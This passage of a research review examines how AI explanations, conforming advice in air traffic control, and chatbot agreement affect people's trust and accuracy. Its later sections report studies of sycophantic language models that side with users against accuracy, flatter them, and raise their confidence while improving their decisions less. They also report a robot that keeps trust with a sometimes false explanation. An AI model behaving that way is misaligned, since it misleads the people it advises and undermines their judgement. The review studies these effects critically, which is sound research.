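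Participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bad explanations are harmless. It does suggest that an explanation can increase people's reported trust in a machine without making them follow it more often, so a rise in reported trust is not enough to show that people were persuaded.

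### Trust and shifted responsibility

Explanations could also help and harm the same person at once. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the two effects. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data to make it wrong on half of the cases. Participants received no feedback.

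When there are two possible answers, advice from an AI that is right half the time is no better than chance. Here it made participants less accurate, because on average they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to a right one on only 0.6.

After the task, participants rated how clearly they understood the AI's reasoning, how much they trusted its competence, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of harmful switches. Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same view of its responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (coefficient −0.26). But people who found the reasoning clearer also trusted the AI more and held it more responsible, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches. The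 path through trust contributed +0.21 and the path through responsibility +0.22, so the net effect was +0.17, meaning that finding the reasoning clearer was associated with more harmful switches overall.

Matschak and colleagues explain the path through responsibility by people's need to justify themselves. People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it, but that reason is weaker if they feel the decision is partly the AI's, much as people in a group put in less effort when others share the work.

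This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured trust and responsibility by asking participants at the end, so people who had followed the AI a lot may have reported trusting it because they had followed it. Seeing the explanations was only weakly correlated with trust in the AI (0.10) and with harmful switches (0.11), and correlations this small can easily arise by chance in a sample of 200.

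Matschak and colleagues also stress that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. Yet finding the AI clear also had a net effect of +0.17 on helpful switches. People who felt they understood the AI made more switches of both kinds, as we would expect if they were more easily persuaded but no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Reasoning traces and exam problems

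Users of language models now constantly see explanations for answers they often can't check. To reproduce that situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes to people who had finished high school. These participants knew enough to follow an argument about a problem but usually not enough to solve it.

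Each participant judged whether the AI's answer was right on eight problems. It was right on four. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that makes its reasoning trace public. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

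- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with a for-and-against explanation, in which that model argued both sides

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the for-and-against explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the gap is the difference between the first two columns, and false trust is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

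| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

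People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Every kind of explanation helped them do so, and the reasoning trace helped as much as the for-and-against explanation. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but it was highest with no explanation.

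The paper also reports each group's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted), which imply similar rates of accepting wrong answers. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. This is about 55% for the trace group (76.0% × 42.1 ÷ 57.9), 53% for the answer alone, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the for-and-against explanation. These rates differ from those in the table by about a percentage point, which is enough to reverse the tiny difference between the trace and the answer alone.

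The AI was right half the time, which makes this a good test of the persuasion view. If an explanation raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the gains and losses would cancel and the share of correct judgements would stay at 53.8%. That share was higher in all four groups with explanations. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the predicted pattern because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

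The ratings that participants gave after each problem are better evidence for the persuasion view. When people said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. The one-sided explanation, which a different model had written afterwards, got the most favourable ratings. Palod and colleagues suspect that models trained to satisfy their users write explanations that leave people feeling they understand. But participants who already believed an answer may have been more willing to call its trace helpful.

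These differences rest on few people. With 25 participants each judging four wrong answers, there are about 100 judgements per condition, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% with the for-and-against explanation amounts to about seven judgements. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way, and would be wider after allowing for each person contributing several judgements. The best-supported difference between any explanation and the answer alone is the rise of almost 15 points in right answers accepted with the reasoning trace, and even that is borderline given how many comparisons the table allows. The experiment can't rank the explanations or establish that a for-and-against explanation reduces overreliance, but it does give a reason to test one on many more people.

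The ranking would also depend on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right nine times in ten, and people's acceptance rates for right and for wrong answers stayed the same, they would judge about 71% of its answers correctly with the one-sided explanation and 66% with the for-and-against one. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be correct 90% of the time.

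## The view that automation should work the way its operator would

Some human-factors researchers argue that automation should solve problems the way the person using it does. They say that experts reject sound advice when it differs from how they would have done the job themselves, and that an aid helps nobody if its users reject it. Unlike adding an explanation, which is meant to help people decide whether to follow the machine's answer, this approach would change the answer itself.

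In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) gives the fullest statement of the case, which he developed with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn. He defines strategic conformance as how closely a machine's solution and apparent reasoning match the human's. Operators can't see a program's reasoning, so they infer it from what the program proposes. If it proposes turning the slower of two aircraft behind the faster one, a controller who would have done the same will probably assume the program's reasoning matches their own, even if it used a very different calculation.

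### One conflict, several safe solutions

An air traffic controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. To resolve a conflict between two aircraft there, the controller tells one or both to change heading, altitude or speed so that they keep the required separation.

A controller can usually keep two aircraft apart with any one of several instructions. For example, if two aircraft at the same altitude and speed are converging at right angles, the controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right should give way. Many controllers disregard this and turn one aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs little further monitoring. Others prefer to turn both so that they share the delay.

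The best solution depends on how one weighs extra distance, fuel and the attention the two aircraft will need afterwards. Most programs calculate the solution that scores best on fixed criteria, while people tend to take the first one that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. Westin thinks this difference helps explain why controllers have rejected several decision aids.

One of these was the User Request Evaluation Tool, which predicted conflicts. Controllers found it too slow because they had often spotted the conflict before its advice arrived, and they used it mainly to replace flight strips and amend routes. Late advice would be a nuisance even if it matched a controller's methods, so this case only partly supports Westin.

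The Controller Resolution Assistant came closer to what Westin has in mind. Its designers at Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organisation, collected the strategies that controllers use, and for each conflict the program listed about four solutions meant to suit most controllers. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but they often checked whether a suggestion would work and spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they would have chosen. Preferences also varied by place, with Lisbon controllers favouring turns and Malmö controllers favouring changes of altitude. Westin concludes that automation should fit the individual, because a program that fits the average controller will still suggest solutions that many controllers would not choose.

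Westin expects experts to benefit from using a machine that suggests what they would have done anyway, even if its advice is no better than their own solution. Controllers can judge a familiar suggestion quickly, which saves effort when traffic is heavy. They also need to use a system before they can learn how far to trust it, and may never start if its first suggestions look wrong to them. For this reason he thinks conformance may matter most when a system is new.

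According to Westin, a program can match someone's method only if that person solves similar problems in similar ways, and matching individuals is pointless if everyone uses the same method. Matching individuals may also be unwelcome where people work in teams, because a controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the last one was doing. Westin also repeats an earlier warning from Kirwan and Flynn that automation copied from controllers will make controllers' mistakes.

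### Advice from the controller's own past

To test the idea in a European project called MUFASA, Hilburn, Westin and Borst needed automation that closely matched each controller, but none existed, so they faked it. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first handled short traffic scenarios by hand, using a display that marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers met the same conflicts several times without knowing it.

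Two weeks later the controllers worked through the scenarios again, this time with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by moving the other aircraft or by changing speed instead of turning. All the advice was safe. In some runs it took effect only if the controller consented, and in others it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it.

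Controllers accepted 76.2% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. This is good evidence that matching a controller's own solution affects acceptance, because the researchers controlled what each person saw and nobody knew the advice came from a recording.

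The experiment compared controllers' own solutions only with colleagues' solutions chosen to contrast with them, so it can't show whether controllers would prefer their own solution to one optimised by a program. Because every suggestion was safe, the researchers could measure how often controllers accepted good advice but not how often they would have caught bad advice. Controllers might miss a replay of their own mistake because it still looks sensible to them.

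The idea of using replays came from an earlier experiment by Fuld and colleagues, which offers one hint to the contrary. Operators watched disguised recordings of their own work and were more willing to attribute their errors to the automation than to themselves. People may therefore judge their own mistakes more harshly when they think a machine made them. MUFASA could have tested this by replaying some faulty solutions, but its advice contained none.

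### Why controllers turned down their own solutions

According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%. The researchers suspected that controllers might be inconsistent, resist advice from a machine, or not have understood what the display was suggesting. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three possibilities in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with 14 Swedish participants (five experienced controllers and nine trainees).

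All 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. How consistent they were depended on how much detail the researchers used to describe their solutions. Seven regularly turned the first aircraft they dealt with so that it passed behind the other, four regularly turned it to pass in front, and three did each twice. But only three regularly turned the same aircraft to the right. Four preferred to turn both aircraft, which a description of the first instruction alone would miss. Westin's thesis pools these results with the Irish data and also found that controllers were consistent about the broad plan but not about details such as the direction and size of a turn.

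The MUFASA replays reproduced those details, so a controller might reject a left turn they had chosen two weeks earlier because they would now turn right.

But inconsistency probably explains only some of the rejections. Suppose one replay in four differed from what the controller would have done that day, and controllers rejected those replays as often as they rejected a colleague's solutions (43% of the time). They would then have rejected about 11% of all replays for this reason, less than half the actual figure. For all 61 rejections to be explained this way, controllers would have to have changed their minds more than half the time.

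The test for bias against machines involved only the five experienced controllers. They saw advice labelled as coming from either a controller or automation, and they accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance could hardly differ between the labels. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. On a questionnaire, participants rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and noticeably closer to their own way of solving conflicts (a difference of 19% of the scale), although the solutions were the same under both labels. With so few people, this is weak evidence of bias, but it suggests that a label can change how closely people think advice matches their own method.

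*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) also reports an experiment with the nine trainees that tested the effect of the display. One display showed which headings were blocked at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed every blocked combination of heading and speed at once. The choice of display made no difference to acceptance. Trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the one in MUFASA, but a difference of two suggestions could easily be chance.

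The trainees said that the fuller display made it much easier to understand the thinking behind a solution. Yet it showed only the traffic situation and gave no reasons for the advice, so they had worked out the understanding they reported for themselves. A few also used speed changes more often with the fuller display. Westin notes in the thesis that the researchers had recorded the trainees' own solutions on the plainer display, so these may no longer have matched what the trainees would do on the fuller one. If a person's method depends partly on the display, a program that has learned the method may have to relearn it whenever the display changes.

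### Personal, group and optimised advice

A real program would have to learn each controller's method from examples, a practical problem the MUFASA team avoided by using replays. Westin and colleagues took this on in the Italian and Swedish experiment, part of a later project called MAHALO. Of the 34 controllers, 32 provided usable data. The 18 in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and the 14 in Sweden averaged 16, both far more than the group at Shannon.

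Each controller first solved six conflicts six times each by hand. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice was supposed to match the individual controller. The team tried to train a neural network for each person, but there was too little data for the networks to work properly. Instead, the researchers looked for a consistent pattern in each controller's six solutions to a conflict and constructed the advice from that.
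- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the pooled solutions, 720 for the Italian version and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also drew on the Italian data. The network took a picture of the conflict and matched it to a small range of turns, such as 11 to 15 degrees, for one of the aircraft.
- Optimised advice took no account of what controllers preferred. A program learned by trial and error how far ahead to look and how much separation to aim for, so as to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

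Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back to supervise an automated agent that handled routine traffic and gave advice on conflicts. They dealt with two of the original conflicts, one with paths meeting at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. Each conflict appeared nine times, so every controller saw each of the three kinds of advice on each of the three displays: the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram, and the heading with a diagram and text.

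Westin and colleagues recorded whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how far the separation they achieved differed from the separation proposed, and how long they took to respond. Controllers also rated their agreement, workload, and understanding, and how similar the advice was to the solution they would have chosen. The agreement ratings differed in each case.

| Country and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice with significantly higher agreement |
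|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over both personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | None overall; ratings varied with the display |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

In Sweden, controllers generally accepted personal advice as given but tended to modify optimised advice, especially on the 134-degree conflict. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers usually accepted optimised advice unchanged and made small changes to the rest. They departed from the proposed separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimised advice and 1.62 with personal advice. Controllers agreed significantly more with personal advice than with optimised advice in one of the four cases, and the reverse was true in another. *Strategic Conformance*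 had given reason to expect a more consistent advantage for personal advice.

The results from the two countries can't be compared directly because the optimised advice differed. In Italy it came early, about 20 seconds into a scenario, and proposed a small turn that left the aircraft fairly close together. In Sweden it came after at least a minute and a half and left a much wider gap. Swedish controllers may have disliked that advice because it was late and cautious, regardless of their view of optimised advice in general.

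The Italian result is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Controllers there rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice was, so the personal advice evidently didn't capture how they worked. This is unsurprising, because it was based on six examples, and most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction and separation across those six. It also couldn't represent some controllers' methods. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's closing report on CORDIS, the European Union's research site, acknowledges that every suggestion moved just one aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

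In all three cases where agreement clearly differed, controllers tended to agree most with the advice they rated most similar to their own solution. This fits the idea that similarity matters, even though the researchers failed to produce it reliably, but liking the advice could also have raised the similarity ratings. Controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, just after responding to the advice, and someone who liked a suggestion might well say they would have done the same. Participants who saw identical advice under a "human" label seem to have done this. MUFASA is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers knew which solutions were the controller's own.

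### How transparency lowered acceptance

Westin and colleagues predicted that controllers would respond better to advice when the display explained more. They found no overall effect of the display. If anything, controllers accepted and agreed with the advice less when the display gave more information.

They suggest that the extra information exposed disagreements. Controllers could see in the text how much separation the program was aiming for, and they turned out to have firm individual preferences about separation. To check this, the researchers split the controllers in each country into two equal groups, based on how close the separation they had usually left when working by hand was to the target of the optimised advice. When the display gave more explanation, the group closer to the target responded as well or better, while the other group generally responded worse. On the fullest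 display in the Italian 134-degree conflict, the typical controller in the closer group left the proposed separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

These groups had only nine members each in Italy and seven in Sweden. There were 84 possible comparisons across seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict, and about four would pass the usual significance test by chance. Eleven passed, and in ten of those the close group responded more favourably. The exception was in Italy, where the controllers whose preferences were further from the target agreed more with the optimised advice when they saw only the proposed heading. The measures overlap, so the ten results aren't independent, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

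The fuller displays seem to have helped controllers see whether the advice suited them. If explanations mainly reassured people, the displays should have raised acceptance for everyone. Helping controllers judge the advice is closer to what Chen and colleagues wanted from transparency, but they wanted operators to reject wrong advice, whereas these controllers were modifying safe advice. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, both groups moved the aircraft closer together than the program had proposed. The published measures can't show whether this saved distance or merely satisfied a habit.

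In design guidelines drawn from the project, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*) go further and conclude that personal advice works best with little transparency, because controllers don't need reasons for a system that is "doing the right thing". The experiment offers little support for this. Controllers agreed less with personal advice as the display showed more in only one of the four cases, and the advice wasn't reliably personal to begin with.

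The phrase also implies that the controller's preferred solution is the right one. The guidelines sort automation into four types, according to whether it conforms to the controller and whether the controller understands it. They describe all automation that conforms as doing the right thing and all automation that doesn't as doing something strange. This may do little harm when several solutions are safe. But when the controller has missed something, a conforming program would miss it too, and a controller who saw no reasons for its solution would be less likely to notice.

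### From acceptance to better traffic control

The case for conformance also depends on traffic becoming safer or flowing better, or controllers being able to handle more of it, when they accept more of a machine's advice. Neither experiment measured this. They measured acceptance, agreement and response time, which describe how people react to advice. A controller who rejects a safe suggestion and gives another safe instruction loses a few seconds at most.

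Even the change in workload is uncertain. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded MAHALO, lists reduced perceived workload among the project's benefits. Westin and colleagues found that the kind of advice significantly affected workload in only one of the four cases, the Italian 134-degree conflict. Workload ratings there rose as the advice became less personal, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly. Because the study compared only kinds of advice, it can't show that advice reduced workload compared with having none.

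The closing report gives a reason to doubt that conforming advice reduced workload. A controller who receives a program's suggestion may still work out a solution, and then has to read the suggestion and compare the two. If conforming advice removed the extra reading and comparing, it might at best return workload to what it would have been without any advice.

A comparison with manual control could have settled this, and both teams had some of the data for one. In MUFASA, the simulator showed a running score for resolving conflicts and directing aircraft to their exits. The researchers used the score to keep controllers motivated and to distract them from the repeated conflict, but didn't include it among their outcome measures. In MAHALO, the same controllers had solved the same two conflicts by hand, so the researchers could have compared separation and extra distance flown. However, an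 automated agent also took over the routine work in the later runs, which would have confounded the comparison. The closing report lists human and machine performance among the project's questions, but its results concern how controllers responded to different kinds of advice, and it doesn't compare them with manual control.

Agreement may not even reliably predict acceptance. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, point out that a controller under time pressure may accept a solution they disagree with. A high acceptance rate in a busy sector could therefore mean that controllers approve of the advice or that they have no time to replace it.

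Cocchioni and colleagues are more cautious about results than about transparency. They warn that a program trained to mimic a controller could make the air traffic system less efficient, and recommend testing personalised advice against performance targets even where controllers are consistent enough to make such advice feasible. They prefer a system that looks for the best solution over one that aims mainly for full conformance. The system would adjust its solution to the controller's preferences where this made the solution only slightly worse, for example by letting each controller set a preferred separation. Where there were good grounds to go against a preference, the system would explain why its solution was better.

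In the follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues propose changing the degree of conformance over time. A new system would first give advice that closely matched each controller's method. Once controllers trusted it, it would gradually introduce better solutions that they wouldn't have thought of, and so become a kind of trainer. This answers the objection that conforming advice adds nothing, but it depends on trust carrying over from familiar to unfamiliar advice. The simulations in MUFASA and MAHALO were too short to show whether trust carries over.

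Under the plan, controllers would also form their trust while the machine is agreeing with them, when they learn little about how good its independent judgement is. Westin acknowledges in the thesis that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform, and he regards this as an ethical problem for their designers. The same effect makes sycophancy a concern in language models.

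## The objection that conforming wins approval at the expense of results

The objection to conforming automation is that people may rate it more highly even though it helps them less. A machine that does what its user would have done is least useful when the user is wrong. In the earlier example, a person is right in 70 of 100 cases and a machine in 80, choosing between two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56 cases, only the person in 14, only the machine in 24, and neither in 6. The machine's advice can correct the person only in the 24 cases where the machine alone is right. If the machine switched to the person's answer whenever they disagreed, it would agree with the person in all 100 cases instead of 62, but it would be right in only 70, and the person would gain nothing from it. However, the person doesn't know the right answers, and every answer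 this machine gives looks right to them.

### Following the expected plan or explaining a better one

Researchers in human-aware planning, a branch of AI concerned with machines that take people's expectations into account, have put a price on conforming. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, start from two descriptions of a task: the one a robot plans with, and the one a person believes it plans with. Where these differ, the robot's best plan can look foolish to the person. The robot can follow the plan the person expects, or something close to it, and bear the extra cost. Or it can follow its best plan and tell the person enough about the differences to show why that plan is best. (What people expect of a robot isn't always what they would do themselves, but a program that could copy its user faces much the same choice.)

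In the main example, a commander directs a robot through a damaged building using a map drawn before the damage. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects the robot to take, and a collapsed wall has opened a shortcut. To justify the shortcut, the robot has to report three changes to the map. It could instead clear the rubble from another corridor, which is slow but leaves only one change to report.

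Chakraborti and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the lowest value of

explanation length + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

Explanation length is the number of corrections the person needs before the plan seems best to them. The designer sets α, the weight given to extra plan cost relative to extra explanation. A low α favors plans that need less explanation, which suits a robot with a poor radio link or a commander too busy to listen.

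The average costs and explanation lengths from a small study by the same researchers show how the choice shifts. The figures come from different sets of maps, but the table presents them as if they described three plans for one map.

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Corrections needed | Total, α = 0.1 | Total, α = 0.3 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, explained | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
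| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Expected plan | 16 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The robot follows the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, the best plan when α is above 0.5, and the compromise in between. The expected plan has almost three times the cost of the best plan.

People also sometimes asked for an explanation when the robot conformed. In the study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each plan was the best available. They could give up a few points to see an explanation, and did so about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map.

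The formula counts only the burden on the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effort a person spends understanding a plan or an explanation. It also assumes that the robot's description of the task is correct. If the robot's map is wrong, its explanation will pass the error on to the commander.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had a robot leave the planned route, and its explanation sometimes turned out to be wrong. Eighty-two people, mostly students, followed the four-legged robot to a supply drop on a simulated military mission. The researchers told them that they had to keep strictly to the planned route, which crossed a bridge. The robot did so in a training mission, but in the main mission it left the route before the river was in sight.

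Half the participants had a robot that gave spoken updates. As it turned, it said it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. The other half had a silent robot. At the end, participants read either that the shortcut had helped them arrive two minutes early or that they had met quicksand and the mission had failed.

The turn lowered trust in the silent robot but not in the robot that explained itself. Just after the turn, the two groups' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and by the end of the mission the gap was 0.8 points. The mission's outcome had a larger effect than the explanation, as people whose mission succeeded gave final ratings 1.6 points higher than people whose mission failed. The explanation did not change how much a failure lowered trust. Participants whose robot explained itself reported no more workload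 than the others and did equally well at a side task of counting barrels.

These results suggest that a machine can keep people's trust without conforming, as long as it explains why it departs from the plan. But the robot gave the same explanation in the missions that failed, where the riverbed had not fully dried up. Participants had to follow the robot and couldn't see the river, so they couldn't check the explanation. They kept trusting the robot because of a reason that was sometimes false, as the persuasion view would predict.

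The experiment doesn't show how departing from the plan affects results, because the researchers scripted the outcome. It also didn't include a robot that kept to the bridge in the real mission, so it doesn't show how much trust a robot gains by conforming. People might also have trusted the talking robot more simply because it talked, although its updates made no difference to trust during training, when everything went to plan.

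### Chatbots that take the user's side

A robot conforms through its actions, but a chatbot can also conform by endorsing its user's beliefs. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, observe that a chatbot tends to affirm a user's hunch that films are getting longer, and tends to affirm the opposite hunch too. They attribute this partly to training in which people's feedback on the model's answers shapes its behaviour. If people rate answers that agree with them more highly, such training will produce more agreement.

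Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer AI that agrees with them, and how that agreement affects their judgement. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

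In two experiments, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In a third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were when the reply approved, on scales of about seven points.

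| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |

The first two experiments support the objection best because they have an outside standard, though it is only the verdict of a Reddit forum. By that standard, the approving replies were wrong, but people rated them higher and shifted their views towards them. The messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict also support the objection. Among people who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

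The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody had judged who was right in those conflicts, and some participants may well have been. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was also told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People may have been rating down a chatbot that blamed them for everything, rather than rewarding one that flattered them. A neutral chatbot might have settled this, but Cheng and colleagues left one out because people had often taken neutral replies as approval.

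In the second experiment, people who believed the reply came from an AI also rated it lower and trusted it less than people who believed a person had written it, but it swayed their view of the conflict just as much.

Political opinions show a similar effect. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot came away with more extreme views and more confidence in them. They enjoyed these conversations because of the validation, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. But a stronger opinion about gun control isn't a mistake in the way a missed lesion is, so these experiments can't show that agreement made anyone's judgement worse.

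### Approval of a more accurate assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared less extreme assistants, using four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. On general-knowledge questions with no user pushing for an answer, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time. On another set of questions, a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. Afterwards, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, the mildly agreeable one 45% and the strongly agreeable one 9%.

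Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On average, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the ordinary version 4.41 and 4.26. So people preferred the ordinary version, which gives way fairly easily, to the one that holds its ground. The two agreeable versions give way more, but neither scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on these measures.

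The accuracy figures come from a simulated user, while the ratings come from real people debating questions of opinion, so nobody in the experiment preferred a wrong answer to a right one. People may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of the way it disagreed. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of tone from that of agreement, because their instructions changed both.

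A second study, with another 198 people, did measure a result. Each person drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised the drafts. An automated grader scored the emails without being given the version each person had used. The scores showed some improvement in every group and no significant difference in final quality between groups. Complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task for honest criticism to matter much.

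### What agreement does to decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, come closest to testing the whole objection, because they measured both accuracy and approval. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to save and how much to give to a stranger. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, including an estimate of someone's tax bill. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a few minutes with a chatbot. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

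The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the share was 77%. The ordinary chatbot drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect either way. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

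On decisions with a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people without help. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less, though this difference wasn't significant in every analysis, and it left people more certain of their answers. The extra agreement therefore seems to have reduced the gain in accuracy while raising confidence, which is consistent with the objection.

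However, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were if anything less keen to use it again. Together with the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected, this suggests that people dislike being opposed but don't want unlimited agreement. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most users like.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because more than a third of the considerations it raised still went against the user, who may not have thought of them. Their data fit this explanation, since across tasks the share of a chatbot's arguments that supported the user was a better predictor than its flattery of how far it moved people's decisions. But every chatbot they tested was sycophantic to some degree, so the experiment can't show how much more accurate people would have been with one that gave both sides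 equal weight.

Agreement could do more damage when the user starts with a misconception. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. The 24 cases in the opening example where only the machine has the right answer are similar.

### Agreeing on method and agreeing on facts

Defenders of conforming automation can reply that they propose none of this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists AI experiments that variously defined sycophancy as agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, backing a user's politics, or failing to question how a user has framed a problem. An air traffic program that turns the aircraft its controller would have turned does none of these. It makes no claim about where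 the aircraft are, and if both turns are safe and equally short, it can follow the controller's preference without making the result worse.

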